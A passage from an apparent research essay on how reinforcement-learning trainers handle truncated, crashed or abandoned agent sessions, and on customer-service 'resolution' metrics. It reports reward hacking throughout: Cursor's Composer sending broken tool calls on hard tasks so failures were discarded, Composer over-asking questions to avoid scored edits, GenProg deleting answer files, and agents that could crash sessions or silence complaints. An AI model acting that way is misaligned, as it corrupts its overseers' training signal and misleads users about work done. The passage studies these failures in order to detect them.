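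Masking such sessions would risk training the model to run out of time. The average reward at the start of the successful run was about 0.35, and an unfinished session was less likely than that to contain a working repair, which meets the p-below-b condition. The comparison is rough, because each issue has its own baseline and the unfinished sessions probably involved harder issues.

### Escape or useful reasoning

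Answers could get longer under masking because the model avoids a penalty by not finishing, or because it can reason for longer. The evidence suggests that both happen, in proportions that depend on the limit and the model.

The experiment by He and colleagues is the strongest evidence for escape. The model finished less often and solved fewer problems within the limit, as the theory predicts when answers are removed before scoring. Liu and colleagues' results at 32K also support escape, since the masked model wrote longer answers without being more accurate. MicroCoder's gains from extra room are evidence for useful reasoning. The experiments on Qwen3 models also found evidence for useful reasoning, because masking lowered the share of truncated answers that were endless repetition. Repetition would be the easiest way to run out of room, so a model that was only avoiding punishment should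 have used it more.

None of these experiments measured whether a model was more likely to write a long answer when it was about to fail. To find out, a trainer could let every answer run up to 32K tokens and record whether it was correct, but mask any answer longer than 8K when updating the model. The trainer would then know the result of every answer that finished within 32K, including the masked ones.

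Two comparison runs would start from the same model. The first would mask the same number of answers, chosen at random. Gholipour et al. recommend this kind of control for separating the effect of a selection rule from the effect of using less data. The second would mask nothing and reward every answer for its final result, to show how much longer answers get when long reasoning is useful and there is no punishment to avoid.

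At regular intervals, the trainer would stop a sample of answers at 6,000 tokens and generate, say, 16 continuations of each. The share of continuations that succeeded would estimate the answer's chance of success at that point. If the model had learned to escape, answers whose estimated chance was below the problem's baseline would increasingly run past 8K, and few of them would be correct even at 32K. This would happen much less in the comparison runs. If the model had learned to reason usefully, answers would also get longer in the run without masking, and the extra tokens would raise accuracy. If it had learned both, some answers would show the first pattern and others the second.

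Researchers can already find out how unfinished attempts would have ended by letting them continue, as *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* did with truncated attempts. *ESPO* (2026) tested a method that stops unpromising answers early and treats them as failures, and let the stopped answers run on to count the method's mistakes. Gholipour et al. report a 2.7% rate of stopping answers that would have succeeded.

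### Compromises

A graded penalty like DAPO's is a middle option between fully punishing unfinished attempts and fully masking them. It encourages the model to finish before it reaches the limit, while a correct long answer still gets a higher reward than a wrong short one. The penalty's steepness and starting point matter, as the collapse in *Kevin* shows.

Conditional masking, as in MicroCoder, reduces what a model gains by avoiding a result. Its repetition test catches only the crudest padding, though, and a model could pass it by writing varied but useless text. The random draw is harder to get around because it lowers the average value of every unfinished answer, whatever it contains.

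Liu and colleagues recommend masking truncated answers only in the early stages, when the limit is short and many of them are sound. In their experiment, an 8K stage first lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 48.4% to 44.6%, but the 16K stage that followed raised it to 56.7%, compared with 51.8% for a model that had skipped the 8K stage. Li and colleagues found the opposite with programming problems, where a short early limit reduced the length and variety of answers, and raising the limit later didn't fully repair the damage.

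If many good answers hit the limit, raising it may be the simplest fix. *What Broke & Why* raised the limit after masking had discarded most of a training batch. The training loss had not shown the cause.

A trainer can also score whatever the model completed before reaching the limit. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) puts several problems into one prompt and gives credit for each correct answer that comes before the limit. If four attempts at a set of three problems all end unfinished, with zero, one, two and one correct answers, their advantages are −1/3, 0, +1/3 and 0, so the model can still learn from the comparison.

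SWE-Master adopted a similar rule in place of a zero reward for every unfinished session. When an agent runs out of time or steps, the trainer automatically submits its current code and gives half the usual reward if the code passes. The agent also sees how many steps it has left. Under this rule, an agent never gets a larger reward for running out of time than for submitting the same code voluntarily, and the trainer gets a result from sessions that masking would have discarded. With this rule, training stayed stable, and the 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 57.8% to 61.4%. Forced submission works only if the agent's files survive the end of the session, and they may not if one of its commands crashed the machine.

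## Engineering audits: separating system faults from failures the agent caused

When a machine crashes while an AI agent is working on it, the trainer has to decide whether the agent caused the crash. Agents in training usually work in sandboxes, isolated computers that hold the files and programs for one task. Sandboxes can fail to start, run out of disk space or lose their connection, and a trainer who scores all such sessions as failures will sometimes penalize good work.

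Sandbox faults can be common. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that while the KwaiKAT team was training an earlier coding model, the reward rose slowly and training often collapsed. The team blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. When they audited a sample of early rollouts, they found that about 16% contained at least one fault caused by the sandbox rather than the model.

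Large software images had filled the disks to about 95%, and the constant clean-up slowed the sandboxes so much that 6–7% of all rollouts timed out and were invalid. Deleting unneeded images earlier cut this to below 1%. A separate bug gave wrong settings to some verifiers, the programs that check the agent's work, and in effect reversed the reward on 6–7% of samples. Fixing it cut that rate to below 1% too. The total share of rollouts with sandbox errors fell from about 16% to below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. The new model's training also differed in other ways, so the repairs may not explain the whole improvement.

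Scoring sessions lost to sandbox faults as 0 would teach an agent to avoid long sessions, even when the task needs them, because a session with more steps has more chances to hit a fault. If every session were equally likely to be lost, the zeros would add noise without favouring any behaviour, because every policy would lose the same share of its successes. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into an agent's training with a probability of 0.5%, and about 9% of sessions were affected, as expected if each session had about 19 chances to fail. At the same rate, a session with 100 steps would have a 39% chance of a fault.

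A fault can also mislead the agent during a session. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the sandbox returned an injected out-of-memory error. The model wrongly treated the error as part of the task, changed its next action, and never found the real bug.

Excluding faulty sessions avoids punishing long ones, but it also removes long sessions from the log more often than short ones, even if the trainer identifies every fault correctly. An agent that is unlikely to succeed could also make its session more likely to be excluded just by issuing more commands, without causing any fault itself.

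### Rules for excluding sessions

*GLM-5* (2026) and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describe two large language models, give nearly the same rule. The trainers record why each rollout failed and exclude it if the environment collapsed. If more than half of the rollouts in a group remain, the trainers copy valid ones to restore the group's original size. Otherwise, they discard the whole group. In a group of eight, four exclusions remove the task from that update, along with any failures that were clearly the agent's fault. Tasks that often crash the sandbox would then contribute little to training.

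Song, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGym II*, trained models through existing agent programs such as OpenClaw and Claude Code. They ended sessions at a time limit. They discarded sessions with an explicit sandbox failure, such as an HTTP error or a failed start, before computing advantages. An explicit error is better evidence of a system fault than a missing response, but an agent could also cause one by running a command that cuts the sandbox's connection.

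Song and colleagues also discard a session if the record of its model calls splits into too many branches. A branch forms when, for example, OpenClaw asks the model to retry a malformed tool call. They say that too many branches typically means repeated or failed generation, which can be the agent's own failure. Excluding such a session treats it more leniently than a wrong answer. The rule didn't prevent real improvement, since a model with 30 billion parameters gained 10 points on their benchmark with OpenClaw and 15 with Claude Code. They would need to track the number of discarded sessions during training to find out whether the rule also encouraged malformed calls.

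*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, gives every session a typed termination reason, so the trainer can distinguish a completed task from one that used up its budget, overflowed the model's context or hit an execution error. For coding tasks, it tags a session "ABORTED" if the sandbox fails to start, the verifier times out or the connection drops. It removes aborted sessions before computing advantages, but gives a score of 0 to sessions that fail their tests.

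A record of how a session ended may not be enough to identify the cause. Chang and colleagues treat verifier timeouts as unrelated to the policy, but the verifier runs its tests on whatever the agent left in the sandbox. If the agent wrote an infinite loop, a test that calls it could run until the verifier times out, and the trainer would then exclude a failure that the agent caused.

Some systems drop sessions without checking what went wrong. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash training system, describes starting more sessions than the trainer needs and stopping once enough have finished. This raised throughput by 7–16% in real environments because the trainer no longer had to wait for slow or broken ones. It could also drop sessions that were slow because the agent was stuck. *GLM-5* describes a rule, aimed at very long sessions, that discards any session begun under a version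 of the model that is now too old. In both cases, a session that would have scored badly can be left out because it took too long, even if nothing crashed.

Restarting a failed session has a similar effect if the trainer keeps only the attempt that finishes. Zhou and colleagues instead save the sandbox and the model's context together, so an interrupted session can resume from its last saved step. Resuming this way was 1.5 to 3.5 times faster than their baseline recovery method. It keeps the earlier work in the record, but an agent that caused the crash would get another chance unless the trainer also recorded the first attempt as a failure.

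### The AppWorld protocol

Pu and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they assigned blame for failures when training their agent on AppWorld, a benchmark built around everyday applications. Several sessions can share a server process, called a worker, so one agent's code can end another agent's session. The rule for assigning blame depends on where the fault began.

| What went wrong | Treatment |
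|---|---|
| The agent wrote an infinite loop or a runaway series of requests | Scored 0 |
| The agent's own code used up the session's memory | Scored 0 |
| The agent's requests corrupted only its own session | Scored 0 |
| Another session used up the memory and the system killed the worker | Set aside |
| The worker crashed or stopped responding | Set aside |
| Corrupted data spread between sessions | Set aside |
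| A request failed in the infrastructure | Set aside |

Suppose two agents share a worker, and one fills the worker's memory, so the operating system kills it. The agent that filled the memory should score 0, and the trainer should set the other agent's session aside. This requires the server to track which session used the memory. If the server records the crash as a system fault for both sessions, the first agent's failure isn't counted.

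The trainer sets sessions aside before scoring the group, so a false zero doesn't lower the group's mean, as it would have in the example with eight rollouts.

Pu and colleagues then divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which can greatly increase what an agent gains from a mistaken exclusion. In their groups of 32 rollouts, if 31 succeed and one fails, the failure has an advantage of about −5.6. If the failure is wrongly blamed on the server, its advantage is 0. The incentive to have a failure excluded can therefore be strongest on tasks that the agent has almost mastered, although it seldom fails on them.

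Pu and colleagues acknowledge that their method of assigning blame is a heuristic. Wrongly excusing the agent biases the results upward, and wrongly blaming it biases them downward. They know of no exact method when an agent can run arbitrary code inside the environment's own processes.

They also didn't count how many sessions they set aside at each step, so they can't give an exclusion rate. They say that retraining the model with every excluded session scored as a failure would give an upper bound on the selection effect, but they didn't do this. Their logs show that no responses were aborted during text generation over the 90 training steps, but this doesn't cover faults in the application server.

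Before the server was stabilised, similar training runs levelled off with the agent completing about 47% of tasks. Afterwards, comparable runs reached 73–74% in the same evaluation. The largest effect of any single training choice tested was 17.4 percentage points, so the server mattered at least as much as the algorithm.

This gain can't be credited to the exclusion rule alone, because the new server also limited each worker's memory, replaced unhealthy workers and isolated sessions from one another. Pu and colleagues can't separate the benefit of fewer false failures from the benefit of losing fewer sessions. The improvement is strong evidence that repairing the environment helps, but it doesn't show how often the server wrongly excluded failures the agent caused.

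The final model completed 86.9% of the ordinary test tasks and 67.6% of the harder ones, so at most 13.1% and 32.4% of its attempts could have ended in crashes. Those limits still leave room for the model to have learned to crash when a task goes badly, especially on the harder tasks.

### Penalising an agent for producing nothing

In software repair, Pu and colleagues gave a score of −0.2 for a crash, a timeout or a missing patch (a set of changes to the code), 0 for a patch that failed its tests, and 1 for a patch that passed. This deters the agent from crashing but gives it a reason to submit any patch, however poor.

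Suppose an agent near its time limit has a half-finished repair. If it continues, it has a 50% chance of finishing in time, and the finished patch would have a 40% chance of being correct. If a correct patch scores 1 and a timeout carries a penalty of 0.2, continuing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The agent does better by submitting now if its unfinished patch has more than a 10% chance of passing. Without the penalty, the patch would need more than a 20% chance.

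This incentive can be much stronger than a penalty of 0.2 suggests. Pu and colleagues used groups of 16 rollouts for software repair. If one rollout produces a wrong patch and the other 15 produce nothing, dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong patch an advantage of about +3.9. A lone correct patch among 15 wrong ones gets the same advantage. Training could therefore reinforce a useless patch on a task the agent can't yet solve as strongly as a rare success on another task.

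Chang and colleagues identified this problem while training an agent to search the web. They stopped dividing by the standard deviation because the division gave small differences in reward as much weight as large ones. In a comparison that changed nothing else, the agent scored 55.8–64.8 on held-out questions without the division and 49.7–58.7 with it. In the example above, removing the division would give the lone wrong patch an advantage of 0.19 and the lone correct patch an advantage of 0.94.

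In the same project, Chang and colleagues originally gave a bonus for any final answer in the required format, and the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching. They removed the bonus, but they give −0.1 to a session that uses up its budget without answering. Once the trainer subtracts the group mean, this penalty has the same effect as a bonus of 0.1 for answering, so the model keeps some incentive to guess when its budget is running out. They also require at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward, but a guess that earns 0 still avoids the penalty.

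Neither project's results suggest that such guessing became dominant. Pu and colleagues' model improved from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and Chang and colleagues' model improved on all three of their search benchmarks. But these benchmarks score an honest report of failure the same as a useless answer. The difference matters to users because a wrong patch may take longer to deal with than a message saying the agent couldn't find the fault.

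In *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark of building-engineering tasks, some agents produced files that looked valid without completing the required simulation or data collection. A penalty for empty results can't have caused this, because the benchmark didn't train the agents with one, but the example shows how hard such failures can be to notice. A trainer could reduce the incentive to produce such files by scoring an explicit report of failure as 0, the same as a wrong patch, and reserving −0.2 for crashes and silent endings.

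### How benchmarks treat the same faults

Benchmarks need a similar rule when they compare finished models. The research group Epoch AI describes the one used by DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software tasks that is unrelated to the DeepSWE agent whose trainers masked timeouts. An attempt counts as a failure if the agent runs out of time or overflows its context. The benchmark excludes attempts with errors caused by the model's provider or the infrastructure, so its score is the share of the remaining attempts that pass.

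Counting timeouts as failures removes the easiest way for an agent to keep a failed session out of its score, which is to run out of time. But it may penalise a model for its provider's problems, since slow responses leave less time for the task. A crash that the agent caused could still raise the score if the evaluator classified it as an infrastructure error.

Each model attempts every DeepSWE task four times, or 452 attempts in total. Suppose a model passes 226 of them and the evaluator excludes 12. Its score is 226 out of 440, or 51.4%. Counting the excluded attempts as failures gives 50.0%, and counting them as successes gives 52.7%. If the evaluator published the number of exclusions, readers could calculate this range and see whether it could change a model's rank.

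Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure configuration can move scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between leading models. The time and memory allowed for each task help determine which sessions fail, so the time limit and the agent's behaviour may jointly cause a timeout.

Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, addresses this by adjusting the limits. Its developers ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that didn't affect the final results. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors, and most of the rest are refusals or responses that exceed the output limit. This leaves the evaluator fewer doubtful cases to classify.

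Pu and colleagues were stricter in their software evaluation than in their AppWorld training. They couldn't obtain the sandbox images for five of the 500 SWE-bench tasks, so they scored them 0 instead of excluding them. This could lower the result by at most one percentage point, and it keeps the denominator at 500 for every model.

### What an audit should report

An audit should first give the number of sessions started and the share excluded for each cause. *SWE-Next* (2026), which collects software tasks for training agents, classifies its failed runs in a useful way:

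| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The patch failed at least one target test | 75.7% |
| The run ended without a valid patch | 13.2% |
| The agent found only part of the problem | 8.7% |
| The environment or testing software failed | 2.4% |

Excluding the last group would change the success rate very little, but excluding every run without a valid patch would change it much more. These figures are shares of failures, so calculating the exclusion rate also requires the total number of runs.

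The audit should give separate figures for each model, because an average can hide large differences. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act through a body, reports how many failed attempts it excludes from its analysis of the stage at which agents failed. In one setting, it excludes 163 of 221 failures (74%) for Gemini 4 Argon but only 41 of 340 (12%) for GLM 5.3 Flash. Across all eight agents, 422 of the 500 excluded attempts have no recorded trajectory, and the benchmark attributes 339 of those to the agents. These exclusions are reasonable in an analysis of stages, but in a success rate they would favour some models far more than others.

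The trainer should also break down exclusion rates by task difficulty. Suppose half of the sessions are on easy tasks and half are on hard ones, and the trainer excludes 4% of each group at the start of training. If the rates later become 1% on easy tasks and 7% on hard ones, the total is still 4%, although the agent may have learned to crash on hard tasks. The trainer should set the difficulty levels before training, using the original model's success rate and counting faulty sessions as failures, because excluding those sessions could make a hard task look easy.

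Changes in the exclusion rate during training would show whether an agent was learning to get its sessions excluded. Chang and colleagues already monitor the share of answers that reach the length limit, and they mask those answers in mathematics and coding. During coding training, they raised the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens in response to truncation. Trainers could track sandbox exclusions in the same way, but they would need to allow for changes in session length. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a fault, doubling a session from 40 steps to 80 raises its expected exclusion rate from 3.9% to 7.7%. A larger increase would suggest that the agent had started to cause faults.

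To test whether the agent caused the failures, the trainer could run a small, random share of sessions with the original model on the same tasks and machines. A general server problem would affect both models, so a higher fault rate per step in the trained model would suggest that its behaviour caused the extra faults. The trainer could also replay the commands from a sample of excluded sessions in fresh sandboxes. If the same command crashes the sandbox again, the agent probably caused the original crash. Because some cases will remain doubtful, the audit should also report the result with every exclusion scored as a failure. Ideally, the trainer would repeat the training under that rule.

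## Reports from deployed assistants: broken tool calls and abandoned chats

The clearest report of a deployed AI system learning to keep failures out of its training data comes from Cursor. In an undated post, Jackson and colleagues describe how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. The post was out by March 2026, when AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) discussed it. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, which imitate the user's computer fairly well but not the person directing the work, so Cursor also trains on the responses of real users.

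Each training cycle begins with the current version of Composer serving users. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions. Software in the editor turns users' actions into signals, which Cursor converts into rewards. The trainers then adjust the model's weights and test the new version, including on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench. If they find no significant regressions, they deploy it. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version in training. Training on older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The reward is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch.

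Cursor hasn't published the reward function, but part of the reward comes from the model's edits. In randomised tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits persisting in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These are good signs, but a model could improve the first two without writing better code. Edits would persist more often if the model attempted only safe ones, and a user who gives up sends no follow-up. Cursor doesn't report sample sizes or how many edits each version made.

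### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format that the editor carries out. Cursor originally discarded training examples with calls the editor couldn't carry out because they broke the format, much as other developers discard sessions spoiled by a server fault. Composer then learned to send broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward, as the p-below-b condition predicts. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

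Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" this trick and broke the calls "deliberately", but the company offers no evidence about what the model represented internally. AI Beat's more cautious reading is that the model did not know it was gaming anything and that training found the behaviour with the least penalty.

Cursor doesn't disclose how often Composer sent broken calls, how long the behavior lasted or how much the fix reduced it. It also doesn't report an ablation comparing two copies of the model trained identically except for whether the trainer discards broken calls. Without this evidence, other explanations remain possible. Hard tasks may need longer and more complicated calls, so an untrained model might also break more of them on hard tasks. Reinforcement learning can also damage a model's formatting in general. The small web-research model in *SynPlanResearch-R1*,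 for example, collapsed into malformed calls.

Cursor's explanation would be more likely if the rate of broken calls rose on hard tasks but stayed steady on easy ones. It would also be more likely if the rate fell after the fix but not in a copy of the model still trained with the filter. Cursor's engineers presumably saw some such pattern, because they have the data and changed the training in response. The report is therefore good evidence that the problem occurs in commercial training, but it can't show how large the effect was.

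### Clarifying questions

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. They noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

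A broken tool call removed the example from the training data, while a clarifying question left the conversation on record but let the model avoid the action that the reward was meant to score. A trainer can safely penalize every invalid call, because no user wants one, but penalizing every question would teach the model to guess what an ambiguous request meant.

Cursor doesn't explain the quirk, but one possible cause is a reward based on the average quality of the model's edits. Suppose Composer receives 100 requests and edits the code each time, and users keep 70 of the edits, including only 6 of the 20 made on the riskiest requests. If the model instead asks a question on those 20 and makes no edit, users keep 64 of the remaining 80 edits. The average rises from 70% to 80%, but users get six fewer good edits. Requests with a 75% chance of a good edit used to raise the average but now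 lower it, so asking about those too raises the average further and leaves users with even fewer good edits.

If a kept edit earned 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0, the incentive would reverse. The model would gain from editing whenever the chance of a good edit was above 50%, however many questions it had asked before. That threshold might still be wrong, because a question takes up the user's time, but the habit would stop growing.

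### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step between the user's action and the reward may contain a flaw. But they say cheating is also "harder for the model to get away with", because real users notice when their work isn't done, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Each attempt to cheat then reveals a flaw in the training system.

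Real users can help by complaining, trying again or switching to another model when they get a broken tool call, but these reactions affect training only if the trainer keeps the examples in which they occur. Cursor was discarding the examples with broken calls. The company says its own monitoring revealed the drop in edits, but it doesn't explain how it noticed the broken calls. In both cases, training with real users rewarded the behaviour until engineers stepped in.

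The company's argument also overlooks sessions that are never recorded. Jackson and colleagues reason that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must by definition improve the model. That is true of a reward averaged over all sessions, but a reward computed only from recorded sessions, even one that scored each of them perfectly, would still be higher for a model that kept its bad sessions out of the record. In a simulation, the trainer can at least count the rollouts that never return.

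Missing outcomes may matter more as tasks get longer. Composer now receives feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours. Users would then judge finished work, so Cursor would get fewer but clearer signals. Each missing outcome would leave several hours of work unmeasured, and users would have more time to lose patience and leave.

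### Earlier cases from digital evolution

Programs learned to exploit crashes and missing files long before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who improve programs by repeatedly copying and varying the ones that score best. One comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an infinitely large board. One student's evolved neural network could play on squares extremely far away. When it did, opposing programs enlarged their internal copies of the board to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed. A crash counted as a forfeit, so the network won many games.

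The tournament counted a crash as a loss for the program that crashed, which is the usual way to handle hidden failures. This works only if a program can't make its rivals crash, and AI agents that share a server sometimes can.

Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one experiment, it scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. Several plainly broken candidates got perfect scores. One had deleted the answer files, and the test gave full marks when it found nothing to compare. These stories show that the effect needs no intelligence, since evolution only keeps whatever scores well. We can't tell from them how common the effect is, because the editors chose the most surprising of 90 submissions.

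### What counts as a resolved chat

GenProg's test treated missing evidence as success, and many companies that sell AI agents for customer service similarly treat a chat as a success when the customer stops replying. Their agents answer questions in a chat window and pass the conversation to a human employee if they can't help. The companies report the share of chats that the agent "resolved", and some charge for each resolved chat.

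The table compares their definitions for cases where the customer has gone silent without asking for a human. It draws on Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (for Intercom, whose agent is called Fin), Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* (for Salesforce), HubSpot's *Analyze customer agent's performance*, Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, Zendesk (2026), Ada's *Resolution rate optimization* and Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions*.

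| Vendor | A silent chat counts as resolved if | Otherwise it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Fin's last message was an answer | Abandoned |
| Salesforce | It had at least two turns and the last feedback, if any, wasn't negative | Not resolved |
| HubSpot | The agent shared a source or performed an action, and 72 hours have passed | A "deflection", if no employee took part |
| Microsoft (agents that plan with generative AI) | The agent wasn't waiting for the user's input when the session timed out | Abandoned |
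| Zendesk | The agent responded to a request that it had identified | Unassisted |
| Ada | A language model judges the answer relevant, accurate and safe | Not resolved, or excluded if the customer never asked for help |
| Atlassian | The answer was complete and a language model judges the chat resolved | Not a resolution |

Intercom acknowledges that if a customer gets an answer, becomes frustrated and leaves, its rule counts this as an "assumed resolution", for which it charges $0.99. Fin tries to detect frustration and hand such customers to an employee, which Intercom doesn't charge for. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge. But a user of its forum points out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) that this correction misses people who email or phone instead.

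A business can set Intercom's Fin to collect information before it hands a customer over to a person. Under Intercom's rules, if the customer asks for a person but goes silent before providing that information, the chat still counts as resolved, even though the customer has explicitly said that the answer wasn't enough.

Salesforce announced that it would not charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under the formal definition a Salesforce executive gave Martin, Salesforce waives the charge only if the customer gives negative feedback or asks for a human. After two turns and two hours of silence, the chat counts as resolved and the business pays $2. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, the executive replied that Salesforce can't see why customers close a tab or what they do next.

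Salesforce also reports that its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. Elsewhere, Salesforce defines a resolution on that site as an interaction that ended without a handoff to a human, and it separately tracks resolutions that customers confirmed. If the 70% uses this definition, it includes everyone who asked a question and gave up. The number of confirmed resolutions would be more informative, but the announcement doesn't give it.

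HubSpot finalizes a chat's resolution status 72 hours after the customer's last message, and later negative feedback can't change it. A handoff prevents a chat from counting as resolved only if the visitor initiated it, so a chat can still count as resolved after an employee is assigned to it. HubSpot warns that some customers whose chats count as deflections may have left without an answer, but it also describes a high number of deflections as a sign of efficiency.

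### Letting a language model judge the silence

Unlike a timer, a language model that reads the transcript can recognise a wrong answer or an annoyed customer. After 72 hours without a reply, Zendesk has a language model check whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk bills only for chats that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions". It calls the rest "contained resolutions".

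Until May 18, 2026, Zendesk calculated its reported resolution rate by dividing verified resolutions by all conversations. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the rate is now less strict because the numerator also includes contained resolutions, which Zendesk's own model didn't confirm as solved. Suppose 1,000 conversations include 400 verified resolutions, 200 contained ones, 300 handoffs to employees and 100 exchanges of small talk. The rate rises from 40% to 60% although the agent hasn't changed. Zendesk warned customers to expect a rise, and the dashboard shows the two categories separately, so readers can still calculate the old rate.

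Ada counts a chat as resolved only if its model judges it resolved. Starting in November 2026, it is introducing an "excluded" category for spam, bare greetings and messages unrelated to the business. The resolution rate is then resolved chats divided by the total of resolved and unresolved chats. Excluding chats from the denominator is generally risky, but this rule depends on what the customer wrote, and the agent has less influence over that than over whether its own tool calls are valid. Past conversations keep their old classification, so a change in the rate during the transition may come from the new rules.

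In an account published by OpenAI, Ada reports that an earlier version of its judge agreed with a human reader 80–90% of the time. But neither the judge nor the human reader can tell from the transcript whether the instructions worked once the customer tried them.

The effect of the judge's errors depends on their direction. Suppose the agent solves 60% of chats and the judge is wrong about 15% of them. If the judge is wrong equally often about solved and unsolved chats, the measured success rate is 57%. If every error is a failed chat marked as solved, the measured rate is 75%. Training an agent to satisfy the judge would push the errors in that second direction, because the agent would be rewarded for any answer that reads well, whether or not it works.

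### Guessing or asking

Intercom counts a chat as resolved if the user goes silent after an answer, but records no resolution state if the user goes silent after a clarifying question. Microsoft similarly treats a timed-out session as abandoned if a plan was still waiting for the user's input. An agent trained on a rate calculated this way could gain by guessing when it should ask, which would be the opposite of Composer's incentive.

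Suppose a customer's request is vague. If the agent guesses, it is right 40% of the time. Half the customers who get a wrong answer leave silently, and the other half ask for a human. If the agent asks a question first, 30% of customers leave without replying, but it answers the rest correctly 90% of the time.

| The agent's choice | Chats solved | Chats counted as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 40% | 70% |
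| Ask first | 63% | 66.5% |

Guessing scores higher although it helps far fewer people. If the vendor instead excluded chats that ended on an unanswered question, asking first would score 95%, but the agent would also raise its score by asking in many cases where it already knew the answer.

None of the seven vendors' definitions mentions training a model on the resolution rate, so they don't show that any of these agents has learned to guess. But people also use the figures to judge help articles. HubSpot ranks articles partly by the resolution rate of the chats that used them, and Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* advises businesses to revise articles with few resolved chats. An article so confusing that customers give up could therefore look better than one that prompts a useful follow-up question. *Fin AI Agent reporting* also notes that Intercom reports assumed and confirmed resolutions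 separately, which lets a business see how much of its rate comes from customers who stopped replying.

### How silence changes the score

Suppose that in 1,000 chats, 400 customers confirm that their problem was solved, 200 say it was not, and 400 leave silently. An analyst can drop the silent chats, count them as solved, or count them as unsolved. The table also shows two ways the figures could change. In one, 100 unhappy customers who would have complained leave silently instead. In the other, 100 satisfied customers leave without confirming that the answer helped.

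| | Confirmed | Unsolved | Silent | Rate if silent chats are dropped | Rate if they count as solved | Rate if they count as unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 200 | 400 | 67% | 80% | 40% |
| 100 more unhappy customers leave silently | 400 | 100 | 500 | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| 100 more satisfied customers leave silently | 300 | 200 | 500 | 60% | 80% | 30% |

When unhappy customers stop complaining, the measured success rate rises by 13 points if the analyst drops the silent chats and by 10 points if the analyst counts them as solved. An agent could cause this rise without solving any more problems, for example by making it harder to find the option to reach a human. The Skype bug that hid poor ratings had a similar effect.

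Counting silence as failure removes this incentive but creates others. In the last row, the agent has solved as many problems as before, yet its score falls by 10 points. A complete answer that needs no reply would score lower than one that prompts the customer to write back. The agent could also raise its score by pressing customers for confirmation, especially at a vendor such as Intercom, where "Ok thanks" counts as confirmation.

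### Good abandonment

Search engines faced this problem first, because a user who reads the answer on the results page has no reason to click. Li and colleagues called this good abandonment, but they identified it from researchers' judgements rather than users' reports. Chuklin and Serdyukov object in *Good Abandonments in Factoid Queries* that these judgements don't prove users were satisfied.

*Leaving So Soon* asked users why they abandoned searches, both in a survey about past searches and at the moment they abandoned one. Satisfaction was a common reason, but about one abandonment in five was unrelated to whether the user was satisfied. A customer-service chat can end for similar reasons, such as an interruption or a dead battery, so a vendor can't classify every customer who stops replying as satisfied or dissatisfied.

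The study also trained classifiers to predict why a user had left, using the query, the results page, scrolling, clicks and cursor movements. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* used reading times and touch gestures, which are available even when the user never clicks. Vendors could use similar signals for abandoned chats. A customer who scrolls slowly through instructions before leaving probably has a different reason for leaving than one who closes the window after two seconds.

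Such a classifier may stop working when the agent changes. If training makes answers longer, customers will take longer to read them whether or not they help, and a classifier that links long reading times with satisfaction will overestimate satisfaction with the new agent. The share of good abandonment also depends on the question. Someone who asks about opening hours can leave satisfied after one answer, while someone who disputes a charge usually can't know the problem is solved until the refund arrives. A correction measured on one mix of questions would be wrong for another.

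### Asking a sample of silent customers

A vendor can settle much of this by contacting a random sample of the customers who left silently. Suppose 300 of the 400 silent customers at the start had their problem solved, so the true success rate is 70%. If the vendor contacts 100 of the 400 and everyone answers, about 75 will say that the chat worked. Applying this 75% to all 400 silent chats adds 300 successes, bringing the total to 700 out of 1,000.

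The estimate stays at 70% in the other two rows of the table. When 100 unhappy customers join the silent group, that group's success rate falls to 300 out of 500, or 60%. When 100 satisfied customers join it, the rate rises to 400 out of 500, or 80%. In both cases, the confirmed and estimated successes still add up to 700, so the agent doesn't gain by silencing complaints or lose by giving answers that need no reply.

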